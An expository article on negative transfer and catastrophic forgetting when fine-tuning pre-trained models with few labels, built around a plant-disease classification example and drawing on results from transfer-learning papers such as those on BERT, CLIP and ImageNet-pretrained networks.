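# Negative transfer and catastrophic forgetting when adapting pre-trained models with few labels

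## Pre-training, fine-tuning and learning from few labels

Pre-training means training a neural network on a large general dataset without a particular use in mind. Someone then adapts the network to a narrower job, called the downstream task, usually with far fewer examples. *Transferability in Deep Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Shu and colleagues (2022), describes these two stages as the life cycle of most deep-learning applications. People work this way mostly to reduce cost, since general data is plentiful, while labeling a diseased leaf takes someone who knows plant diseases. This usually works well, but it has two known ways of failing, negative transfer and catastrophic forgetting.

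Suppose a growers' association has 50 photographs of diseased leaves, five for each of ten diseases, and wants a program that names the disease in a new photograph. This is a 5-shot task, where K-shot means K labelled examples per class, and "few-shot" usually means about ten or fewer. The association starts from ViT-Base, a Vision Transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced these networks, which cut an image into square patches and process them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. ViT-Base has 12 layers and about 86 million weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. That is small for 2026, but few-shot studies still use networks of this size.

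### What pre-training rewards

Every kind of pre-training needs an objective, a score that training is meant to improve. In computer vision, the oldest common objective is classification. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.3 million photographs, which people had to label using 1,000 classes, and the network has to predict the class of each one.

A language model's training targets come from the text itself. Next-word prediction trains the model to give a high probability to each word that actually comes next, by raising the sum of log P(xₜ | xₜ₋ₖ, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the word at position t and k is the number of earlier words the model can use. The other common method hides some words at random and trains the model to predict them from the remaining words on both sides.

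OpenAI's CLIP learned from images and text together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for text. Training compared every image with every text in a batch of N image-text pairs. It raised the cosine similarity of the N true pairs, which is highest when two vectors point the same way, and lowered that of the N² − N false ones. With N = 32,768, each batch contained over a billion pairings. This training also lets CLIP classify images without any labelled examples (zero-shot use). It encodes the names of the candidate classes as text and picks the name whose vector is closest to the image's.

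Graphs need a different pre-training method. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as the users of a social network and their friendships. A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of its neighbours (message passing). In *GraphPrompt* (2023), Liu, Yu and colleagues pre-trained such a network on link prediction. For a node v, a node a linked to v and a node b not linked to v, they trained the network so that sim(s_v, s_a) > sim(s_v, s_b), where sim measures similarity and s is the vector of a node together with its surroundings. This pre-training needs no manual labels because the links are already in the data.

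None of these objectives trains the network to tell leaf diseases apart, though a few of CLIP's captions may have mentioned such diseases. The association hopes that what the network learned will be useful anyway.

### Backbone, head and gradient step

A classifier of this kind has a backbone, which turns a photograph into features (768 numbers for ViT-Base), and a head, which turns those features into answers. The ImageNet head has 1,000 outputs and can't be used to classify ten leaf diseases. When moving to a new task, Dosovitskiy and colleagues replaced the old head with a single new layer whose weights all started at zero. For ten diseases, that layer has 768 × 10 weights plus one offset per disease, or 7,690 parameters. *On effects of Knowledge Distillation on Transfer Learning* (2022) reports the same count for a Vision Transformer with a new ten-class head.

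With every head weight at zero, all ten diseases get the same score, so the classifier gives each a probability of 10% whatever the photograph shows. The loss, which measures how bad a prediction is, is usually cross-entropy, −ln P(correct class). Here it is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If training raises the probability of the right disease to 90%, the loss on that photograph falls to about 0.11.

Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and a gradient step moves every weight the other way:

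θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the trainable weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 goes down by 0.02. Most people use a refinement such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients. *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes a typical case, which adds a new final layer for early blight, late blight and healthy leaves to an ImageNet model and uses Adam for the updates.

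### What adaptation changes

The association now has to decide which weights to train. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only the new head. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning lies in between and trains a small set of added or selected weights. For example, the first stage of the method in *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (Ye, Zhou and Zou, 2026) trains only the scale and offset values in the network's normalisation layers. ViT-Base has 25 such layers with 1,536 values each.

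Prompting changes the model's input and leaves all the existing weights unchanged. To prompt with text, the association would need CLIP, whose image network can be a ViT-Base. The association could write a sentence for each disease, as Ye and colleagues did with a template that names the crop and the disease and then describes the symptoms. Or it could use gradient descent to learn the prompt as a set of vectors that replace ordinary words.

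| Method | What training changes in the leaf example | Numbers adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Backbone and head | about 86 million |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (normalisation layers) | Selected backbone weights and head | 46,090 |
| Linear probe | Head only | 7,690 |
| Learned text prompt for CLIP (16 vectors of 512 numbers) | Input to the text network | 8,192 |
| Written text prompt for CLIP | Nothing; a person writes the text | 0 |

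Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this example in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They drew 600 small tasks from a plant-disease collection, each with 2 to 15 classes and at most ten labelled images per class. With CLIP's image network as the backbone, a linear probe reached 75.3% accuracy and full fine-tuning 83.7%. LoRA, a parameter-efficient method that adds small trainable matrices to the frozen ones, reached 83.3%, and learned prompt vectors on the image side reached 85.7%. Zero-shot CLIP reached only 46.0%, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the class names. "Leaf" and "apple" are common words, but a phrase like "cedar apple rust leaf" hardly ever occurs in ordinary text.

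### Why 50 labels leave so much open

The number for full fine-tuning is surprising. Training 86 million weights on a few dozen photographs would be expected to cause overfitting, which means doing well on the training examples and badly on new ones. If all five photographs of rust happen to show a leaf on a grey table, the rule "grey background means rust" fits them perfectly but is useless in an orchard. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) illustrates overfitting with a degree-8 polynomial that passes closer to the training points than a degree-3 one but predicts worse between them. A perfect training score doesn't show that a network will do well on new examples, because large networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, as *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021) recounts.

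Requiring an exact value for each of the ten disease scores on each of the 50 photographs would give 500 equations for 86 million unknowns. Even the linear probe has 7,690 unknowns, so freezing the backbone shrinks the problem without making the answer unique. Jiang and colleagues call updating a large model on a few labels ill-posed for this reason. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that a network with this much freedom has infinitely many settings with zero training error. These settings do not perform equally well on new data.

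When a few labels leave many solutions that fit equally well, the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. For example, a model that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might have a single training example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correct answer of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit it perfectly. Because the two inputs are equal, each gradient step on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount. Training that starts from (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 1), and training that starts from (3, 1) ends at (2, 0). For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, a difference due only to their starting weights.

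*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) states the general result for a linearised network, the straight-line approximation of a network around its starting weights. If the training examples change the weights in linearly independent directions, gradient descent reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Very wide networks behave in nearly the same way. The theorem does not cover a 12-layer transformer, so it is only a guide for the leaf classifier, but it explains why pre-training can matter so much when labels are few. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss and differ only in their starting weights. Whatever the 50 photographs don't determine therefore depends heavily on the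 pre-trained weights, which can help or harm the classifier.

The choice of pre-training should then matter less as labels accumulate, and some evidence supports this. *A100* (2026) compares two image models on 44 disease classes, one built for agriculture and the other a baseline pre-trained on ImageNet-12K, a larger version of ImageNet. With 1% of the labels, the agricultural model led by 2.2 points (86.10% against 83.90%). With all the labels it led by only 0.02 points, but both models were at about 99%, which left little room for a gap.

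Accuracy also depends on the training procedure. On a satellite-image task with one label per class, Luo and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from around 20% to over 60% depending on the learning rates and the number of passes through the data. The best settings also changed from one draw of labelled images to the next. An association with 50 photographs has none to spare for finding good settings, so its result will depend partly on luck.

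To explain why full fine-tuning did not overfit, Luo and colleagues measured how much the weights had changed. In each block of the network, the vector of weight changes had a length of only 0.01 to 0.07. They interpret this closeness to the starting point as a built-in safeguard. Their interpretation fits the theory, but LoRA changed the weights much more, by 0.4 to 1.0, and scored about the same on plant diseases, so small weight changes cannot be the whole explanation.

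### Error on what?

So far, "accuracy" has meant accuracy on new photographs of the same kind as the training ones. Kumar and colleagues write the corresponding error as L_id(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the average loss when (x, y) is drawn from P_id, the distribution that supplied the training data. L_ood is the same average over a different distribution, P_ood. For the growers, L_id is error on the task and L_ood is error on shifted inputs, such as photographs from a muddy field when the training photographs came from a laboratory bench. The two errors can move in opposite directions, and Kumar and colleagues found cases where full fine-tuning had a lower L_id than a linear probe but a higher L_ood.

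Ye and colleagues tested almost exactly this shift. They adapted CLIP with 16 labelled images per class from PlantVillage, a collection that mostly shows single leaves on plain backgrounds. With a ViT-Base image network, accuracy was 89.45% on other PlantVillage images, over 38 classes. It was 49.58% on field photographs from another collection, PlantDoc, over the 21 classes that the two collections share. Not all of the 40-point difference can be attributed to the change of setting, because the classes differ and the second figure comes from a separate training run.

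Adaptation raised the model's score on the PlantDoc field photographs by about 16 points, from the 33.79% that zero-shot CLIP scored on the same images. A low score on shifted inputs does not prove that a model has lost something during adaptation. Showing a loss also requires the model's score before adaptation.

That comparison is also needed for the remaining kind of error, error on old abilities. These are things the pre-trained model could do that have nothing to do with leaves, such as telling dog breeds apart. The growers may not care about them, but someone who wants one model for many jobs will. A linear probe cannot damage these abilities, because it leaves the backbone unchanged and the old head still fits it. Full fine-tuning might damage them, and a test on leaves would not reveal the damage.

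Negative transfer occurs when the adapted model does worse on the downstream task than the same method would have without the pre-trained knowledge. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when adaptation makes the model lose much of the ability it had after pre-training.

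## What counts as negative transfer

The phrase "without the pre-trained knowledge" is the difficult part of that definition, because the knowledge can be removed in more than one way. This problem is older than large pre-trained networks. In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) tried to predict whether a person would accept a meeting invitation. They had 3,966 labelled examples from 21 people, each with 15 features describing the inviter, the proposed meeting and any clashing meetings. In each experiment they chose one person as the target, trained on 2 to 32 of that person's examples and tested on 100 others. The source, meaning the data from which knowledge transfers, was a set of examples from one or more of the other people.

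Rosenstein and colleagues built one simple probabilistic classifier for the source and one for the target. They initially assumed that matching parameters in the two had similar values, though the data could weaken this assumption. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of classifier on the target person's examples alone. Using data from a similar person raised accuracy, while many pairs of dissimilar people showed a statistically significant loss. Both effects shrank as the number of target examples grew. They thought the main challenge was to detect harmful transfer using very few target examples, which is still a problem for anyone with 50 photographs.

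### The same method with and without the source

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, turned this comparison into a formal condition. Let A be a learning algorithm, S the source data and T the target data, and let R_T be the expected loss on new target examples. Negative transfer occurs when

R_T(A(S, T)) > R_T(A(∅, T))

where ∅ means that the algorithm gets no source data. The left side minus the right side is the negative transfer gap. A positive gap means that the source did harm.

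The same algorithm A appears on both sides of the condition, and Wang and colleagues explain why by considering the alternatives. If the condition instead compared the best algorithm that can use the source with the best target-only algorithm, negative transfer could never happen. An algorithm that can use the source can also ignore it, so the best such algorithm is at least as good as the best target-only one.

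Comparing a particular transfer method with the best target-only method is a poor test for negative transfer. Nobody can measure this in practice, since nobody can search through every possible algorithm. The comparison can also attribute a weak algorithm's error to transfer. For example, if a method ignores the source and reaches 30% error on the target, while the best target-only method reaches 20%, this would count as negative transfer although nothing transferred.

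Only a comparison of the same method with and without pre-training can show that the pre-trained knowledge caused harm. Deciding whether to use the method also requires comparing it with alternatives. A growers' association that could get 20% error from a simple classifier shouldn't accept 30% from a pre-trained network, regardless of how that network performs without pre-training.

Jiang and colleagues extend the gap to pre-training by replacing the source data with the pre-training data and the baseline with training from scratch. For full fine-tuning, the baseline is the same network trained on the same labels from random starting weights. The baseline is less clear for a linear probe. Simply removing the pre-training leaves a new head on a frozen backbone with random weights, which is a very weak baseline. *Features are fate* (Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff, 2024) instead compares the probe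 with a network of the same design trained from scratch with every weight updated. This test is stricter and probably more useful. Zero-shot use has no sensible baseline, since a random network can only guess.

The choice matters a lot when labels are few. A ViT-Base trained from scratch on the growers' 50 photographs would probably do little better than the 10% accuracy of guessing at random among ten diseases. A fine-tuned model can't score far below that, so any positive gap in accuracy would be small even if the pre-training were useless.

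### How the gap moves

Wang and colleagues name three factors that determine the gap. The first is the algorithm, because some methods discard misleading source data better than others. The second, which they consider the root of the problem, is the divergence between the joint distributions of inputs and labels in the source and target. In their extreme case, the source labels are random for every input, so the source contains nothing to learn. The third is the number of target labels. More labels strengthen the target-only baseline, which makes negative transfer easier to produce, but they also make it easier for an algorithm to find out which parts of the source are useful.

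To test this, Wang and colleagues damaged the source data. They added noise (rotations, flips, random black and white dots) to each source image with probability ε, and independently gave it a random label with the same probability. One set of experiments used product images from Amazon as the source and photographs from a high-quality camera as the target, with 31 kinds of object. The method was DANN, a network that learns features from which a second network can't tell source images from target images. The baseline was DANN with only target data. The table gives the negative transfer gap in percentage points of accuracy.

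| Target training images with labels | Undamaged source | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

In every row, the gap widens as the source gets more damaged. It also widens as labels increase, except for a drop from 28.4 to 23.2 in the last column. With half the images labelled, even the undamaged Amazon images did harm. With no labels, the baseline scored about 2.5%, roughly what guessing among 31 classes gives, and no source led to a lower score.

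The wrong labels seem to have done more damage than the noisy images. Wang and colleagues also ran DANN from webcam photographs to the same target. When they added noise to every source image but kept the labels correct, with 30% of the target labelled, the gap was −6.5 points. When noise and random labels each affected 70% of the source, the gap was +1.8 points.

To test the effect of the algorithm, they compared eight methods in a few-shot setting, with ε at 0.7 and at most three labelled target images per class. The gap ranged from −6.8 to +18.2 points across methods on the same data, with photographs of house numbers as the source and handwritten digits as the target. They then added a gate to DANN that gives less weight to source examples whose image-label pairs are unlike the target's. This changed the average gap over eight transfer tasks from +3.0 to −7.4 points.

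These experiments support all three factors, but they don't measure harm from pre-training. Except on the digits, both models in each comparison started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and the source being tested was an additional labelled dataset. The sizes of the gaps also depend on how heavily Wang and colleagues chose to corrupt the source data.

### A worked example: estimating a mean

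The simplest case of transfer is estimating an average, which needs no network. Suppose the growers want the average length of the spots on their own leaves. Spot lengths have variance 1, and the growers have measured n spots. A huge survey in another region gives a very precise average for that region, but conditions there differ, so it is off from the growers' true average by δ = 0.5.

If the growers use the survey's figure and ignore their own measurements, their expected squared error is δ² = 0.25 however many spots they measured. If they ignore the survey and average their n measurements, that error is 1/n. The two errors are equal at n = 4, so relying on the source helps with fewer than four labels and hurts with more.

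They could also mix the two, with weight w on the source and 1 − w on their own average. The source contributes an error of wδ, and the measurements contribute random error with variance (1 − w)²/n, so the expected squared error is

E(w) = w²δ² + (1 − w)²/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives wδ² = (1 − w)/n, and so

w* = 1/(1 + nδ²) and E(w*) = 1/(n + 1/δ²)

With δ = 0.5, the lowest possible error is 1/(n + 4), so the survey reduces the error as much as four extra measurements would. At n = 4, the best weight is one half and the error is 0.125, half the error from using either figure alone.

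| Measurements (n) | Own average only | Survey only | Equal mix | Best mix | Best weight on survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.200 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.250 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.07 |

Every column has the same source and target, but the methods differ in when they start to hurt. Relying on the survey alone hurts after 4 measurements, an equal mix hurts after 12, and the best mix never hurts. So it makes little sense to call a source harmful without naming the method that uses it.

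The best weight depends on δ, which the growers don't know. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem for medical data, where a small randomised trial is unbiased and a large observational study may not be. The growers can estimate δ by subtracting their own average from the survey's figure, but the result includes all the random error in their average, so δ is at least as hard to estimate as the mean they wanted. At n = 4 the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as δ. If the estimate were one standard deviation too low, it would be 0, and the growers would put all their weight on the survey. If it were one standard deviation too high, it would be 1, and they would give the survey a weight of 0.2.

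Putting the estimated δ into the formula anyway is still reasonable. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, the expected error at n = 4 is about 0.196, which is worse than the ideal 0.125 but better than the 0.25 from the growers' own data. At n = 16, the expected error is about 0.074, which is worse than the 0.0625 from ignoring the survey, so the method produces negative transfer. This happens because a δ of 0.5 is big enough to matter but too small to detect reliably. Oberst and colleagues prove that the error of this method never exceeds 2.25 times the error from the unbiased data alone when the variances are known and the two estimates are independent.

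An older result shows that when the target is a single number, no method beats the plain average for every possible δ. (With three or more means to estimate together, some methods do lower the total error in every case.) A method that does better than the average when the source is good must therefore do worse for some other source, unless its user knows something more about δ.

### When the starting weights are the source

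Fine-tuning transfers knowledge through the starting weights, which changes the role of the labels. Tahir and colleagues calculated the gap exactly for deep linear networks, which have several layers but can only compute weighted sums of their inputs. The correct source and target answers are each a weighted sum of d inputs. The two weight vectors have length 1 and are separated by an angle θ, so their overlap is cos θ. After pre-training on unlimited source data from very small initial weights, the backbone keeps only one feature, the source direction.

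With n noise-free target labels and n below d, training from scratch leaves an expected squared error of 1 − n/d. A linear probe can only rescale its one feature, so its error stays near 1 − cos²θ, and in large networks it loses to training from scratch once n/d exceeds cos²θ. Full fine-tuning has an error of

(1 − n/d)(2 − 2cos θ)

which is worse than training from scratch whenever cos θ is below one half, for any n below d.

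With d = 500, an overlap of 0.4 and 40 labels, training from scratch gives an error of 0.92, the linear probe about 0.86, and full fine-tuning 1.10, which is worse than always predicting zero. With 200 labels, the errors are 0.60, 0.84 and 0.72. The probe goes from helping to hurting as the number of labels grows, much as the survey did. Fine-tuning hurts in both cases, and more with fewer labels, because the labels leave many directions undetermined and the network keeps the source solution in those directions.

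Fine-tuning from a badly matched start can do the most damage when labels are scarcest. In other cases, negative transfer is mainly a danger when labels are plentiful. That pattern holds for the linear probe here and fits most of Wang and colleagues' table. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) likewise finds theoretical cases in which training from scratch works better once target data is plentiful. Whether real pre-trained networks are ever so badly matched has to be tested empirically, because results from linear networks can't tell us.

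Tahir and colleagues also qualify the divergence factor by showing that standard distances between the source and target distributions do not necessarily predict whether transfer helps. They argue for measuring how much of the target task the pre-trained features can express.

In their model, a carelessly trained baseline can also hide negative transfer. When labels are noisy, the error of the network trained from scratch grows without limit as n approaches d, so pre-training appears to help even when the source and target have no overlap. In simulations, this apparent benefit disappeared once Tahir and colleagues added a penalty on large weights to the baseline.

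### Cases that share the name

Suppose the growers' network gets 20% accuracy when trained from scratch, zero-shot CLIP gets 46%, and CLIP fine-tuned on the 50 photographs gets 40%. The negative transfer gap is −20 points, so pre-training helped. But fine-tuning lowered CLIP's accuracy by six points. This is harm from adaptation, and the growers would do better to discard the fine-tuning and use CLIP as it was, whereas the response to negative transfer would be to discard the pre-trained model.

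Several works still use "negative transfer" to mean that a model performs worse after adaptation than before. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, apply the term to small language models that often score lower after fine-tuning than they did zero-shot. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, adopt Wang and colleagues' gap as their definition. Yet they later credit a face-detection method with avoiding negative transfer because the adapted detector is never worse than the source detector, which is the model before adaptation.

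A robotics example is harder to classify. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) describes editors that correct the actions of a frozen, pre-trained robot policy. One editor, trained on two tasks, succeeded in 87% of attempts at those tasks. On 18 other tasks, its success rate was 5.44%, against 23.00% for the policy without an editor. If the two training tasks are the source, this fits the general condition, because what the editor learned from them reduced performance on the other tasks. Showing that the policy's pre-training did harm would require a different comparison, with a system that doesn't use the pre-trained policy.

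An adapted model can do better on average than a model trained from scratch and still fail on examples that the other gets right. Suppose the adapted model classifies 800 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the model trained from scratch 600, but 30 of those 600 are among the adapted model's mistakes. There is no negative transfer here, because R_T is an average over the whole target distribution. But Yang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer*, use the term for single bird photographs that only the model trained from scratch gets right. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) uses it for single programming tasks that a coding agent solves unaided but fails when it receives memories from other kinds of task. Such cases can reveal how harm happens. In one recurring pattern, the agent made wrong assumptions because a memory resembled the task only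 on the surface.

A count of the inputs that a pre-trained model gets wrong and a model trained from scratch gets right is weaker evidence of negative transfer than a gap in their overall performance, because two training runs of the same method will also disagree on some inputs. To claim negative transfer for part of a task, a researcher can choose a subgroup in advance, such as photographs taken in wet weather, and compute the gap for that subgroup.

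A pre-trained model that does worse than another pre-trained model does not meet the condition either. Jiang and colleagues define the gap against training from scratch, but illustrate it with legal documents, where pre-training on legal text alone beat pre-training on more varied text. The model pre-trained on varied text may still have been far better than one with no pre-training. They also cite a large object-detection dataset on which ImageNet pre-training brought no benefit after long enough training, so the gap was about zero, while negative transfer requires a positive gap.

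*The Magic Correlations* (2026) uses "negative transfer" most loosely, to mean that benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning are negatively correlated. On WinoGrande, a language-understanding test, the correlation was −0.31 in models with 240 million parameters. This makes the score before fine-tuning a poor guide for choosing a model, but all of these models could still have gained from pre-training.

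Other recent work keeps to the condition. *Residual Feature Integration is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer* (2025) compares transfer with training on the target data from scratch. *Mitigate Negative Transfer with Similarity Heuristic Lifelong Prompt Tuning* (2024) looks for increases in test error after transfer between tasks. Its source is a prompt learned on another task, so a positive gap is evidence that the prompt hurts performance, not that the pre-trained model does.

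Part of the confusion comes from continual learning, where a model learns tasks one after another. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) notes that "negative transfer" in that field can mean either that old knowledge interferes with a new task or that the new task erases old knowledge, which is forgetting. For fine-tuning, the same paper defines negative transfer as harm from "certain pre-trained knowledge", so a model can benefit from pre-training overall even though part of what it learned holds it back. The condition can cover this if S stands for that part alone, but the baseline must then be a model that lacks only that part. A model trained from scratch also lacks the helpful knowledge, so comparing against it can't show this kind of harm.

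## How objective mismatch harms the downstream task

Objective mismatch is a difference between what a model was pre-trained to do and what the downstream task needs. It is the usual explanation for negative transfer, but it explains little on its own because almost every pre-trained model has such a mismatch. CLIP, for example, was pre-trained to match images with captions, yet it exceeded 80% accuracy on plant diseases after fine-tuning. Explaining negative transfer also requires showing how the pre-training objective does harm and why that harm outweighs the benefits of pre-training.

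### Four kinds of mismatch

Pre-training and the downstream task can differ in their inputs, label meanings, level of detail and output format.

| Mismatch | Example | Likely route to the new task |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Everyday photographs, then scans of the retina | The network never learned features for tiny spots in tissue |
| Meaning of labels | Leaves labelled by crop, then by disease | Features that signal the crop point to the wrong disease |
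| Level of detail | Broad classes of object, then 200 species of bird | Features that separate similar species are weak or missing |
| Output format | Filling in a hidden word, then judging a pair of sentences | The top layers prepare the wrong kind of answer |

*Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) found that transfer depends on how similar both the inputs and the labels are. Real cases usually combine several mismatches, so it is hard to tell which one caused the harm.

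A missing feature is most serious for a linear probe. Suppose a frozen backbone f produces the same features for a photograph of rust and a photograph of scab, so f(x₁) = f(x₂). A linear head with weights W then gives Wf(x₁) = Wf(x₂) for any W, so the probe can't separate the two diseases however many labels it is trained on. Full fine-tuning can change f and may recover the difference.

A classifier can rely on a strong feature even when a weaker one is a better guide to the label. Suppose a head predicts w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where a positive score means species A. Pre-training has made f₁, which responds to bird feeders, three times as strong as f₂, which responds to the neck. The only training photograph shows species A at a feeder, with features (3, 1) and a correct score of 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at weights (0.3, 0.1), so the feeder contributes 0.9 of the score and the neck 0.1.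 A photograph of species A away from a feeder, with features (−3, 1), then scores −0.8 and is misclassified. If the two features had been equally strong, it would have scored 0. Adding a training photograph of species A without a feeder would move the weights to (0, 1) and correct the error, but a small labelled set may not include one.

For a mismatch to cause negative transfer, four things have to be true:

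1. Pre-training rewarded something other than what the downstream task needs.
2. It therefore left the network with features that are missing, misleading or too specialised for the task.
3. Adaptation with the available labels does not repair those features.
4. The remaining harm is greater than everything useful that pre-training supplied.

Nobody disputes that mismatches exist, but the evidence for the other premises is uneven. It is weakest for the claim that the harm outweighs the benefit.

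### Where the unsuitable features are

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) tested transfer layer by layer. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, added randomly initialized layers on top and trained those on B. If the copied layers suited B, the new network should match the 62.5% accuracy of a network trained entirely on B.

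Splitting a network might itself reduce accuracy, so a control network kept the lower layers of the B network and had the rest retrained on B. Accuracy still fell when the split was in the middle, especially after layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training and retraining the upper layers did not restore that fit. When the split came after layer 6 or 7, the control nearly regained its original accuracy, but the network with layers from A did not. The loss near the top therefore came mostly from features specific to A's classes. The first two layers, which include detectors for edges and patches of colour, transferred almost perfectly.

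A larger mismatch did more harm. When Yosinski and colleagues split the classes into man-made and natural objects, copying seven layers lowered accuracy by 25 points, compared with 8 points when they split the classes at random. This is causal evidence that mismatch makes the top features less suitable, because they chose the mismatch themselves. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the inputs from that of the labels, since both changed together.

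These losses also occur only when the copied layers are frozen. When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers on the random halves, the networks scored on average 1.6 points higher than networks trained only on B. Training for equally long from layers learned on B brought almost no gain, so the improvement came from pre-training on A.

Yang and colleagues looked for misleading features in individual photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, to recognise 200 species of bird. On 3.08% of the test photographs, or about 180 of 5,794, the fine-tuned network was wrong and a network trained from scratch was right.

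Yang and colleagues blurred everything in one photograph except the bird's neck and tail. The network trained from scratch still identified the species, but the fine-tuned network and a linear probe did not. The five photographs with the most similar pre-trained features showed birds with colourful necks, although this bird's neck was dark. They concluded that ImageNet's broad classes had left the neck features undertrained.

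In another photograph, all three networks classified the bird correctly from only its head and tail. Revealing a patch that contained a bird feeder caused the fine-tuned network and the probe to misclassify the bird, while the network trained from scratch kept its answer. Yang and colleagues think another bird class in ImageNet often appears with feeders.

Revealing a patch and watching the answer change is a causal test of what the network relies on. Proving that this reliance comes from ImageNet would also require a second network, pre-trained on ImageNet without the feeder photographs.

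Some of the 3.08% would appear between any two training runs. Yang and colleagues reduced the figure to 2.27% by adding training losses aimed at both weak and misleading features, but this also cut the network's overall error from about 22% to 15%. The network trained from scratch was right on about 14% of the pre-trained network's errors before this change and 15% after it. The added losses therefore improved the classifier, but these figures don't show that they specifically removed harm from pre-training. When labels were scarce, with four or five photographs per species, they raised accuracy from 45.3% to 60.7%.

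### How much fine-tuning repairs

BERT, Google's 2018 language model, was pre-trained to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one sentence followed another. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether its top layers had become too specialised in these tasks to work well on others. They gave random weights to the top one to six layers of the 24-layer version, and to a small layer just below the head, then fine-tuned the whole network. This baseline lacks only what those layers learned in pre-training, so it can show whether that part of pre-training does harm.

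The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. When BERT was fine-tuned on 1,000 labelled examples for three epochs (passes through the data), starting its top layers from random weights instead of pre-trained ones raised accuracy from 52.2% to 66.4%.

Three epochs are only 96 gradient steps here. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with longer training, choosing the best length from options between 200 and 3,200 steps. The table gives average test scores over 20 runs. MNLI, QNLI and QQP use accuracy, and the other two use different measures on a 100-point scale.

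| Task, with 1,000 examples | Standard, 3 epochs | Random top, 3 epochs | Standard, longer | Random top, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 52.2 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 80.5 | 84.6 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 78.6 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent?) | 74.0 | 77.2 | 77.4 | 77.6 |
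| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 45.9 | 47.6 | 48.8 | 48.4 |

Longer training cut the MNLI gap from 14.2 points to 1.3, so most of the gain from random top layers came from faster optimisation. Standard BERT could reach nearly the same accuracy with more steps. The remaining 1.3 points are statistically significant, and the remaining gap on MRPC was 2.2 points. These gaps are the best candidates for lasting harm, though the random-top version had a small advantage because Zhang and colleagues could choose the best number of layers to replace.

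They suspect that the top layers were overspecialised to the pre-training objective. As evidence, the top layers moved less during fine-tuning when they started from random weights. Replacing too many layers lowered the scores, which fits Yosinski and colleagues' finding that lower layers are more general. But random weights also differ from trained ones in scale, and scale alone can affect how fast a network learns. Starting from scrambled weights with the same scale as the trained ones would help separate the two explanations.

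The effect also depends on the model. Random top layers made little difference to ELECTRA, which learned to spot replaced words, or to BART, which learned to restore damaged text. On RTE, a smaller task similar to MNLI, ELECTRA's accuracy fell from 87.1% to 86.1% and BART's from 84.1% to 83.5%. Both models also had a mismatch in output format, so such a mismatch doesn't always make the pre-trained top layers worse than random ones.

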